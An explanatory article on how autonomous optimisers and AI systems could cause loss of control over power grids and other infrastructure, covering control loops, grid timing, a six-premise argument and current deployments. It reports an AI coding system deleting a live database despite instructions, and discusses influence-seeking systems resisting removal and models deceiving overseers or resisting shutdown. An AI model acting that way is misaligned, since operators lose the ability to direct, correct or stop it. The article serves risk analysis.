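# Loss of control over infrastructure to autonomous optimising algorithms

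## How infrastructure is controlled and where optimisers fit in

Loss of control over infrastructure to autonomous optimising algorithms is a scenario studied in both AI safety and safety engineering. A program with the authority to change settings in a power grid, water network, data centre or payment system alters how that system runs, too quickly for people to understand or reverse the changes. Losing control means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. How seriously to take the scenario depends a good deal on what a controller does, how fast its parts act, and what an operator hands over when a program starts choosing the settings. The engineering involved is older than modern AI. Power grids are the clearest examples because their operators publish the timings.

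Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm the public. The US government counts sixteen sectors of it, including energy, water, communications, transport, information technology and financial services. According to the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US standards agency NIST, all sixteen use operational technology, which means programmable devices that monitor or move physical equipment. The program that opens a valve at a water treatment plant is an example, unlike the water company's payroll database, and a bug in it can cause a flood. These systems used to run in isolation, on specialised hardware with their own protocols. Many now run on ordinary operating systems and networks, which makes them easier to manage remotely but, as NIST points out, much less isolated from other systems.

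### One control loop

The basic unit of infrastructure control is the control loop. For example, an operator might want to keep the water in a town's tank, which has a floor area of 100 square metres, at a depth of 4 metres. This target is called the setpoint. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading, 3.9 metres, to a controller, which calculates that the tank is 10 centimetres, or 10,000 litres, short. To turn that into a command, the controller needs a model of the process. A crude model might assume that fully opening the inlet valve adds a net 20 litres a second, in which case the valve should stay open for 500 seconds. An actuator, here the motor on the valve, carries out the command. The sensor then takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. Real controllers do this every few seconds or faster and adjust the valve each time, so the model need not be very accurate.

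Engineers call this arrangement closed-loop control because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the valve would follow preset settings, such as a timetable, regardless of the water's depth. In manual mode, a person does everything.

Loops can also sit on top of one another. A second program might raise the tank's setpoint to 4.5 metres at night, when electricity for pumping is cheap, and leave the first loop to work the valve. According to NIST, cycle times for such nested loops range from milliseconds to minutes. An optimiser often works at the upper level, where it writes the setpoints and simpler loops move the valves to meet them.

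### Where a loop can fail

Things can go wrong without any part of the tank breaking down. If the sensor drifts and reads 10 centimetres low, the loop will hold the true depth at 4.1 metres. If the overflow pipe sits at 4.05 metres, water will run to waste all day while the operator's screen shows the target depth of 4.0.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures in advance. It is based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who models accidents as failures of control instead of looking only for broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt the method to systems that contain AI. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information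 comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways. For example, a valve that fills a tank might stay shut while the tank empties, open when the tank is already full, open ten minutes too late, or open at the right moment but stay open too long. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to deal with where an AI system works much faster than the people in charge of it.

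The last step is to trace each unsafe command to a cause somewhere in the loop:

- The control algorithm may be wrong from the start, or badly coded, or it may have been right until the town grew.
- The process model may not match the process. If the inlet pipe has silted up and delivers half the flow, filling the tank takes 1,000 seconds instead of 500.
- The controlled process may itself fail or change, as when a main bursts.
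- Sensors and actuators can give false readings or stick, and either a reading or a command can arrive too late to be of use.

Most accidents involve several of these at once. Barrett and colleagues adopt Leveson's observation that control systems tend to deteriorate unnoticed. Staff grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, or their understanding of the plant goes out of date, and the weaknesses remain until some event triggers an accident.

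This analysis needs adapting for infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues study a loop in which people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they are trying to control, and they leave automated AI controllers out of scope. An optimiser that runs a water network is in both positions, because it controls the pumps and its operators have to control it. The four places where a loop can fail apply to both loops, but the paper's AI-specific causes mostly concern the one between the operators and the program. The operators' "algorithm", their way of deciding what to do, may be too slow. They may see that they should switch the program off but hold back because the service has come to depend on it. Their model of the program may be wrong if they think it pursues one goal when training produced a slightly different one and no test distinguished the two. The feedback they rely on may also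 pass through the system they are trying to check.

### The time scales of a power grid

A power grid has many layers of control loops that share one quantity, the frequency. In North America, conventional generators turn in step at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and any shortage of supply slows them all down. The frequency therefore shows whether supply matches demand at each moment.

Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) work through a simple case in *Inertia and the Power Grid*. Thirty plants produce 1,000 megawatts each, customers use 30,000, and one plant fails. Customers still draw 30,000 megawatts. The missing thousand comes from the energy stored in the spinning mass of the other 29 machines, about 34 megawatts from each, and they slow down as they lose it. After one second the frequency is about 59.7 hertz. After about two seconds, before anyone in the control room has finished reading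 the alarm, it reaches 59.5, the level at which equipment in most of the United States starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. The frequency reaches that level in about one second if the loss is 2,000 megawatts, and in more than six if it is 500.

Protective relays are the fastest layer. They detect a fault, such as a short circuit, and open a circuit breaker to isolate it. According to the grid operator NESO, fault clearance times in Britain's Grid Code range from 80 milliseconds on 400-kilovolt lines to 120 milliseconds at 132 kilovolts and below. If the breaker fails, NESO says, backup protection on the higher-voltage network has to clear the fault within 0.3 seconds.

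Automatic frequency response comes next. Each generator has a governor, which works like the cruise control in a car and feeds the machine more power when it slows. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, governors act within milliseconds to seconds, independently of the operators and much faster than they could. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025) also describes these primary controls as autonomous and triggered at set thresholds. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course from the Texas grid operator, gives the thresholds. Generators begin to respond at 59.983 hertz. At 59.85, a faster reserve comes in within 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. At 59.70, relays act within half a second to disconnect consumers who have offered to serve as reserve.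 These responses stop the frequency from falling further but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

A central program does that job by adjusting the generators. It uses measurements that control centres typically collect every two to six seconds, and NERC gives this layer of control a time frame of one to ten minutes. In Texas the program runs every four seconds. Economic dispatch, the layer above, calculates how much each plant should produce. ERCOT repeats this calculation every five minutes, and *RTO in America*, a primer from the US energy regulator FERC, gives five to fifteen minutes as the common range for real-time adjustments.

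People mostly handle the slower parts of grid control. They bring up reserves and prepare for the next failure, work that NERC places on a timescale of ten minutes to several hours. In Texas, operators give the instruction to start reserve plants that are not yet running, while the dispatch program calls on reserves that are already online. But dispatchers also make adjustments by hand within minutes, and people chose every threshold in the faster layers long before the fault.

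Infrastructure has long used machines that act before people can, so speed alone is not a good objection to autonomous optimisers. In the older, purely mechanical governors that Denholm and colleagues describe, a pair of balls on a spinning shaft swung inward as the shaft slowed and, through a lever, opened a steam valve. NIST says that engineers may have to automate a process because people may be unable to meet its timing requirements reliably.

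In Texas, the program that runs every four seconds calculates a desired setpoint for each plant, starting from the result of the five-minute dispatch. Whatever chooses the dispatch figures therefore also changes what the generators produce, because the control system carries out the new figures automatically. Relays and governors are a partial exception, since they act on local measurements without instructions from above.

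### What an optimiser does

An optimiser is a program that chooses settings to make a measured quantity as large or as small as possible within stated limits. The quantity is its objective, the settings are its decision variables, and the limits are its constraints. Economic dispatch has this form. A board that the US energy regulator convened under a 2005 law defined it as producing energy at the lowest cost while serving consumers reliably and respecting the limits of plants and power lines (quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Load as a Resource*).

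A toy version fits on a few lines. Plant A produces electricity at $20 per megawatt-hour and can run at up to 400 megawatts. Plant B costs $50 and can run at up to 300. Customers need 500. Write *a* and *b* for the output of the two plants:

minimise 20*a* + 50*b*

subject to *a* + *b* = 500, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 400, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 300

Since *b* must equal 500 − *a*, the hourly cost is 20*a* + 50(500 − *a*), or 25,000 − 30*a*. Every megawatt moved from B to A saves $30 an hour, so the solution is to raise *a* until it reaches a limit. Plant A then runs at 400 megawatts and plant B at 100, at a total cost of $13,000 an hour. FERC describes the real procedure similarly, with operators picking resources from the lowest cost to the highest.

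Now suppose the line out of plant A can safely carry only 350 megawatts. With that constraint in the problem, A drops to 350, B rises to 150, and the bill rises to $14,500. If nobody enters the constraint, the program sends 400 megawatts down the line and overloads it, even though its arithmetic is correct. In STPA's terms, the fault is in the process model, and checking whether the software works as designed would not find it.

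The answer also put Plant A at its limit of 400 megawatts, so the plant cannot raise its output if the frequency falls. This is typical, because a program that minimises cost uses whatever room the constraints leave. A limit that nobody wrote down has no effect on the answer, so much of the safety of the dispatch depends on the list of limits. ERCOT therefore requires each plant's energy and upward reserve together to fit under the plant's upper limit. Before every dispatch cycle, it also runs a security analysis that turns live measurements, a model of the network and a list of possible failures into new constraints.

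Grid operators optimise, and so do the participants in electricity markets. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, notes that when every participant maximises its own profit, the result is a non-cooperative game, in which each one's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, a company might manage 100,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts and store 10 kilowatt-hours. Its program minimises the customers' total electricity bill, an objective that does not include grid frequency. The decision variables are the charging rates of the batteries in each five-minute interval, and the constraints are each battery's power and storage limits. Together the batteries can supply or draw 500 megawatts, so a switch from full discharge to full charge would take 1,000 megawatts away from the grid, as much as the failed plant in the example from Denholm and colleagues.

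### Rules, solvers and learning systems

Programs called "algorithms" differ greatly in how predictable their behaviour is. Three kinds matter for infrastructure.

Fixed-rule automation, such as a relay that disconnects a factory when grid frequency falls to 59.70 hertz, follows a rule that someone wrote. An engineer can read the rule, test it and say what the device will do at any frequency. The remaining questions are whether the threshold is right, whether the device works, and what happens when thousands of devices follow the same rule at once.

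When a solver works on a fixed model, as the dispatch program does, people write the problem and the program finds the answer, which may surprise them. They can still check any answer against the constraints, and they can find out what led to it by changing one number and solving again. The doubts are about whether the objective measures what the owners care about, whether a constraint is missing, and whether the data describe the grid as it is now.

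A learning system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, so it may respond badly to conditions that the data did not contain. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, December 2025), nine security agencies from seven countries warn of models that grow less accurate as a plant changes, and of decisions that staff cannot explain and so cannot easily correct. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also give different outputs for the same input, because their makers usually build in some randomness, and they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for operational technology. They also say that predictive models typically work close to the equipment and language models in the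 business offices.

An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step approval. A dispatch program's decision variables are written down, but an agent's include every command its accounts can issue, even those nobody considered when setting it up.

In practice, systems combine these categories. The battery company might use a fixed rule to disconnect any battery whose voltage leaves a safe band, a solver to plan the charging, and a learned model to forecast the prices that the solver uses as fixed inputs. An error in the forecast then causes an error in the plan, even though the solver works correctly. If the company also gives an AI agent the job of maintaining the solver, the agent can edit the solver's objective and constraints.

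## The argument and its six premises

The worry that a program could get ahead of the people responsible for it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener rejected the reassuring view that, because nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in, its owners can always step in and change its course. His argument does not require machines to be cleverer than people.

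### Wiener's argument

A machine that is no smarter than its makers can still be much faster. Its owners may understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism no longer helps. Wiener compares them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat the person who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that the programs had already escaped their makers' complete control. He was right that the makers could not fully predict how the programs would play, but anyone could have switched off the computer in the middle of a game and lost nothing.

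An off switch only helps someone who knows when to use it. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand up because he gets no signal of their position. The owner of a fast machine may be in a similar state, because the machine handles data faster than anyone can, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". People must also be able to find the remedy in time. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

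"Fast" here is relative to how quickly people learn of a problem. Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is a long time, but he took even longer to find out that nobody was buying the bottles.

Wiener concludes that if people start a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with, because it acts too quickly and irrevocably, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His two remedies are to understand machines as fast as they improve and to get their purpose right. Power grids also rely on a third, relays that limit the damage whatever the purpose behind a command. A full version of the argument has to explain why relays would not be enough.

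### Later versions

In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart extended the worry from a single machine to all of civilisation in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat on the scale of human extinction.) Their argument has four steps. Progress in AI may bring very rapid change. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. Events could move so fast that people play almost no part in them. And a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad by their own standards.

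In this argument, "speed" sometimes means how fast new technology arrives or society changes. For a power grid, the speed at which AI systems act matters most, and they may act much faster than the people they replace.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments, three of which are weaker when applied to infrastructure. It may be unclear how much deliberate steering matters to the survival of civilisation, but a grid certainly needs control. The demand for strong evidence before predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity is less of an obstacle to predicting a blackout. AI may not speed up progress more than other technologies do, but this matters little for grids, which already contain equipment that acts in milliseconds. The other two counterarguments are more serious. AI may also speed up the detection of problems and the response to them, and the argument seems to count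 against many technologies without showing which ones deserve the worry. For example, a protective relay fits the step about negligible human involvement, but it makes the grid safer.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines a world whose institutions run on many machine learning systems and pursue what is easy to measure, such as reported crime instead of crime. Some of these systems may also seek influence, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, causing a cascade in which each failure makes further failures more likely.

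The cascade does not require influence-seeking, since brittle systems can fail in this way whatever their objectives. The claim that people could not recover depends on it much more. Christiano says the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. Without those systems, engineers might face a terrible blackout, but the equipment would not resist repair. Christiano also argues that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that alerts them to the larger risk.

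*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which no single actor is to blame. Companies, including utilities, automate their management because companies that don't automate fall behind. They trade with one another faster and faster, each roughly trying to maximise production, and regulators lose track of them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are bad for people, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop. If one firm slows down, its rivals take over its business and the overall trend continues, so fixing or stopping a single system achieves little.

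The story is invented, so it is not evidence that competitive pressure is strong enough to do this. But it shows why a regulator might fail by restraining one company at a time. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure and redesigning how the parties interact. Grid operators have a tool of that kind, because a technical rule for connecting to the grid can bind every company at once.

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, named autonomous AI systems that may evade human control as a potential future risk. The House of Lords Library quotes the speech in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. McCallum said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The quoted passage gives no evidence for the risk and does not explain how it would arise,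 so it mainly shows that MI5 takes the possibility seriously.

### A fleet of batteries

To see what the argument has to assume, suppose the battery company from the previous section doubles its fleet to 200,000 homes. One program still sets all the 5-kilowatt batteries every five minutes to minimise the customers' total bill. The fleet can now supply or draw 1,000 megawatts, so switching every battery from discharging to charging can raise demand by 2,000 megawatts.

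One evening electricity is expensive and every battery is discharging. At eight o'clock the price drops, and the program commands them all to charge. For the grid, this is like losing two large power plants at once. On the 30,000-megawatt grid described earlier, the frequency would fall to 59.5 hertz, where equipment starts cutting off customers, in about one second unless something responded faster.

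The switch is dangerous because it is large and because 200,000 batteries make it at the same time. If it were spread evenly over five minutes, it would add about 27 megawatts every four seconds, which is how often the central program in Texas adjusts its generators, and the grid would have time to respond. The company's staff had neither asked for the batteries to switch together nor ruled it out.

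### The six premises

For a program like this to cause a disaster through loss of control, six things have to be true:

1. Optimisers hold authority over infrastructure, which means that they can change its settings without a person's prior approval.
2. They may act against their owners' wishes.
3. Their effects reach beyond one site.
4. The harm outruns human intervention.
5. Independent safeguards fail. These are protective devices or rules that work without the optimiser and that it cannot alter.
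6. People cannot restore control and service before the harm becomes severe.

The battery company has only the authority its customers signed over, which covers batteries but not generators or relays. A grid operator could also insist on approving any large switch in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, makes the similar point that the damage any AI system could do depends on how critical its surroundings are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. The report's examples of critical surroundings include energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing.

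A program can act against its owners' wishes without disobeying its instructions. The battery program follows its objective exactly, and the bills may well go down. It acts against its owners' wishes only in the sense that they would have forbidden the switch if they had foreseen it. If they had foreseen it and accepted the risk, the regulator would know whom to fine, because the blackout would be a case of reckless management.

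The argument therefore does not require the program or its owners to intend harm, because a solver with a missing constraint is enough. Evidence that AI models deceive their overseers or resist shutdown would make some of the premises easier to believe, especially the one about safeguards, but the argument does not depend on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts dismiss catastrophic loss of control because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. The objection about capabilities is weak against a battery program that needs only arithmetic. Monitoring is a better objection, though here it would have to work within a second.

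How far the effects spread depends on what the batteries are connected to. If they served an isolated factory with its own generators, the program could black out only that factory. A failure at one site can still do wide damage, as when a dam breaks and floods a valley, but safety engineers can at least plan for it at that site.

To step in successfully, people have to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it within the intervention window, the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point at which serious harm becomes unavoidable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for AI decisions that outpace human monitoring and approval. It warns that the people nominally in charge may not have effective control during an incident. One reply is that people can exercise control beforehand. Someone could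 have limited how many batteries may switch at once, just as engineers chose the relays' thresholds.

A power engineer would probably object most to the premise about safeguards. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on how the mathematics of planning and optimisation can keep AI systems within limits, points out that grids already have measurements, alarms and protection logic. It argues that AI components should fit into this arrangement, with monitoring and fallback designed in. In the battery example, relays would disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. If that works, the argument fails, because only some neighbourhoods lose power, and only for part of the evening.

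One reason not to rely too heavily on this reply is that designers typically build autonomous systems for uncertainty they can describe statistically, whereas infrastructure crises also bring cascades and surprises that nobody modelled (*Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026). The paper concludes that neither full automation nor a simple human override is sufficient. It is about AI systems, but an engineer who sets a relay also has to guess which emergencies the relay will have to handle.

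Suppose the relays do not save the grid and the whole region loses power. The company may be able to switch off its program within a minute and regain control of the batteries, but the electricity will still be off. An outage of a few hours is expensive and sometimes deadly, and one of several weeks would be far worse, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly engineers can restart the grid.

All six premises have to hold in the same event, so the argument is less likely to hold than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones held, would give all six together a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The estimates have to be conditional because the premises are not independent. For example, an emergency that leaves operators no time may also be one that nobody designed the relays for. But the premises need to hold together only once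 for control to be lost. If that happened on average once in a thousand years for any one fleet, fifty fleets running for twenty years could expect one such event. These numbers are made up, but they show how a low probability for each system can still add up to a substantial risk across many systems.

Earlier versions of the argument rely on different premises. Christiano's cascade comes closest to requiring all six. Wiener's version does not require effects beyond one site, since a single factory can ruin its owner, and it leaves out safeguards. The AI Impacts version does not require a conflict between a program and its owners, because it assumes that a future without human steering will probably go badly anyway. Critch's slow story does not require a short intervention window, because the production companies take years to do their damage, and the law rather than a relay fails to stop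 them. McCallum warns about systems that evade control, which bears on the premises about owners' wishes and safeguards but leaves the others open.

### What counts as losing control

People who accept all six premises might still disagree about whether to call the result loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, uses a broader definition that covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written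 for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

A relay that trips within milliseconds, as designed, falls outside all three definitions. It is not a general-purpose AI, and nobody has lost control of it. No operator could stop a particular trip, but people still control the relay because engineers chose its threshold and can change it.

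The case of a program that deletes a database, which staff then restore, is less clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss an AI coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They think such cases arguably count as loss of control under the EU Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system. Such cases do not count under the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because regaining control was simple. The 2026 wording gives the same result. RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed and nobody intended the outcome, but whether it was potentially catastrophic depends on what the database was for. Losing the network model that a grid operator uses for dispatch could do far more harm than losing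 a shop's order history.

All three definitions cover a general-purpose AI that nobody can stop, although RAND's also requires that it could do enough damage. None of them would cover the battery program, which is a solver with one job, even if a fault locked everyone out while it kept switching 2,000 megawatts back and forth and left people without electricity. That is an odd result, so for infrastructure it makes more sense to keep the Code's test and drop the restriction to general-purpose models. People have lost control of a system, of whatever kind, when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.

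A broad definition includes minor incidents. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms, and they sort cases by how severe and persistent the harm is. A strict definition suits emergency planning, and Somani and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for containing AI systems that have escaped control, adopts the Safety Report's definition. People looking for early signs of trouble would also want to know about incidents like the deleted database, which a broad definition includes.

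Other parts of the EU Code come closer to the infrastructure scenario than its definition does. It treats harm that moves too fast for countermeasures, chain reactions, and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse as contributing to systemic risk. It also names access to critical infrastructure as a possible source of risk. A developer must normally report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, compared with ten days for a death.

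*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection. It argues that most definitions concern control of the AI, while people care about control of things like their food supply. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and one party can lose control while another keeps it. The battery company kept control because it got the lower bills it wanted, while the grid operator lost control because it could not hold the grid at 60 hertz. Switching off the program will not restore power, which is why the premise about recovery mentions both control and service.

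The definition is very broad, however. A storm that brings down power lines also stops a grid operator from achieving its goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. The definition helps to establish who has lost control over what, but it is less useful for identifying what is new about optimisers.

### Cyberattacks and slow dependence

In an ordinary cyberattack, a person chooses the target and wants the damage. The EU Code lists cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure, separately from loss of control. Security staff look for signs of a cyberattack, such as intruders, stolen passwords and commands from the wrong place. The battery program uses its own account to send commands it has permission to send, so there may be no intrusion to detect. A frequency relay works the same way in either case, because it responds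 to a drop in frequency, whatever the cause.

The two can overlap. An attacker might get into the company's computers and change the program's objective, or an attack might be the shock that starts a cascade like the one Christiano describes. An AI agent might also break into a system that nobody gave it access to, which would be an attack without a human attacker.

Slow dependence on AI is a separate worry. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which incremental changes cause the economy, culture and the state to drift away from what people want. This drift does not require any single failure, whereas a grid failure has a start time that engineers can identify on a chart.

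This contrast differs from the common distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines people's control, and passive loss of control, where people give it up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition, while the 2026 Safety Report concentrates on the active kind. Passive loss of control can also be fast, since people can spend years giving up control and then discover in one second what they have given up. The battery program doesn't undermine anyone's control, and the House of Lords Library, summarising the 2025 Safety Report, classes decisions that are too fast for meaningful oversight as passive loss of control.

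Dependence also makes the sudden scenario more likely. Operators who trust a program give it more authority and check it less, and they may forget how to manage without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support. One study of tumour detection is weak evidence about running a grid, but a similar loss of skill in a control room could go unnoticed until the operators had to take over.

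## How much authority optimisers have been given

Solvers have had the authority that the first premise requires over whole power grids for decades. Learning systems have it mainly in the cooling plant of data centres, within limits that operators set, and the language-model tools that researchers are building for grid operators mostly produce advice. A program has authority, rather than just giving advice, if it can adjust equipment such as valves without waiting for an operator to act.

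### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres, and staff applied them by hand. Two years later the program was controlling the cooling directly, as DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and picks the one that would use the least while meeting a list of safety constraints. The site's own control system checks the new settings against its limits before applying them. Nobody approves each change, but operators can take over at any time.

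Later systems have a similar design, and some control very little. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned controller that adjusts the airflow setpoint while the permitted range of temperature and humidity stays fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a program with more freedom, which researchers tested on two commercial buildings. It chose twelve setpoints and could also switch equipment on and off. The existing controllers worked towards the targets it gave them and took over again whenever it had no safe action available. This handover has a weakness, because the program can guarantee limits on its own commands but can only predict whether future temperatures will stay in range.

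At TenHats, a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, the vendor FLUIX AI (2026) ran the cooling for several months within limits set by the site's operators. The company reports that conditions always stayed within the service agreement. Its modelled saving was 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 17 kilowatts, so a mistake there could overheat some servers but would barely affect the power grid.

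FLUIX AI also says that most AI in data centres only watches and advises. A vendor has an obvious reason to make its own product sound unusual, but a much larger deployment fits the description. In October 2026 the data-centre company Aligned announced that it would use AI agents from the firm Phaidra across its sites. Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that the agents will read data from the power and cooling systems, look for early signs of faults and answer staff's questions, but will have read-only access.

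Operators hand over control to save energy, but how much they save is unclear. Google's original figure of up to 40 per cent less energy for cooling drew criticism because it lacked peer review and outsiders could not reproduce it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The same paper cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in a production data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that the practice is spreading, but warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what an operator would save at its own site. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes one such method, deep reinforcement learning, as still in its early stages in production-scale data centres. Distrust is probably part of the reason, as *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) expects operators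 to be reluctant to let an opaque optimiser run the cooling of a working supercomputer.

### Batteries and chargers

Real fleets of home batteries are now about as large as the invented one. On the evening of 29 July 2025, companies in California discharged more than 100,000 home batteries for two hours in a planned test. The consultancy Brattle put their average output at 535 megawatts, and the invented company's first 100,000 batteries could supply 500. The customers had signed up beforehand, so nobody asked them about each command. But people decided whether and when to run the test, and that decision matters most to the grid.

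People make fewer of the decisions in everyday car charging. A typical smart-charging program asks when the driver needs the car and picks the cheapest hours before that time. The driver can override it, and a home charger in Britain usually draws only about 7 kilowatts. But the cheap hours start at the same moment for everyone, so many cars can start charging at once. Since 2022, British regulations have required new home charge points to delay each change in charging by a random time, up to ten minutes by default, with exceptions for drivers who override the delay and for some services to the grid.

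Such a delay would largely solve the problem with the battery fleet in the previous section, because the 2,000-megawatt change would reach the grid gradually, at about 13 megawatts every four seconds. However, the regulations cover car chargers, not home batteries, so a company that manages home batteries could comply with them and still switch its whole fleet at once.

### Power grids

The solver that dispatches power plants in Texas has far more authority than any of these programs. It runs every five minutes, and when demand reached 85,508 megawatts in August 2023, it was dividing all of that demand among the plants. Operators watch the results and can override them, but they do not approve each one.

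The first premise is therefore true for solvers. The way people have written its problem limits what the Texas program can do. It can adjust each plant's output within the constraints, but it cannot change a relay's threshold, because thresholds are not among its decision variables.

Most newer AI tools have less direct control. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding some of them through its Genesis Mission, including tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. "Manage" and "support" could mean very different amounts of authority.

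*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strict division of labour between language models and conventional solvers. An operator might ask in plain English whether the grid could survive the loss of a certain line. The language model works out which calculations are needed, a solver does them, and a separate check compares the results with physical and operating limits before the operator sees any numbers. The paper assigns the calculations to the solver because a language model can write a fluent dispatch report whose schedule would overload a line, and an operator cannot find the error by reading the report.

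Their tests support dividing the work between a language model and a solver, at least for simple tasks. In scheduling the charging of electric cars, the combined system matched the solver's best answer, while a language model on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the drivers' demand unmet. A second tool, which tries to repair simulated grids that go outside their operating limits after losing a component, fixed 17 of 39 cases. That is enough to make it useful as an assistant, but too few for unsupervised control.

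Utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dangerous weather to avoid starting wildfires. Switching off a few more lines can reroute the power and keep more customers supplied, but a solver takes a long time to find the best ones. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model to imitate the solver's answers and propose a plan quickly. The model may switch off at most three extra lines on a simulated grid of 186.

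That limit still leaves many options, since 186 lines allow about a million combinations of three, or somewhat fewer once the utility has switched some off. Software checks that each plan is in the right format, opens only lines that are still in service and stays within the limit of three. If no plan passes, the default is to do nothing.

Those checks do not establish that the grid will work afterwards. A fuller calculation of voltages and flows can do that, but this design makes it optional when the model is in use. Half of the model's plans failed the fuller calculation before the training. Fewer than 10% failed afterwards, which is still too many if nobody reviews the plans. Chehade and Zhu call the model a candidate generator and expect operators to use it alongside their existing tools. Some learning programs do switch lines by themselves on simulated grids.

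### A reactor controlled from another state

Researchers gave a program limited authority over a nuclear reactor in 2026. Idaho National Laboratory announced the test in July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The reactor was PUR-1, a small one at Purdue University in Indiana. The laboratory's computers in Idaho calculated how to move one auxiliary control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so lowers the reactor's power when moved in and raises it when moved out. The instructions travelled over a link that also involved a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia, and nobody at Purdue moved the rods by hand.

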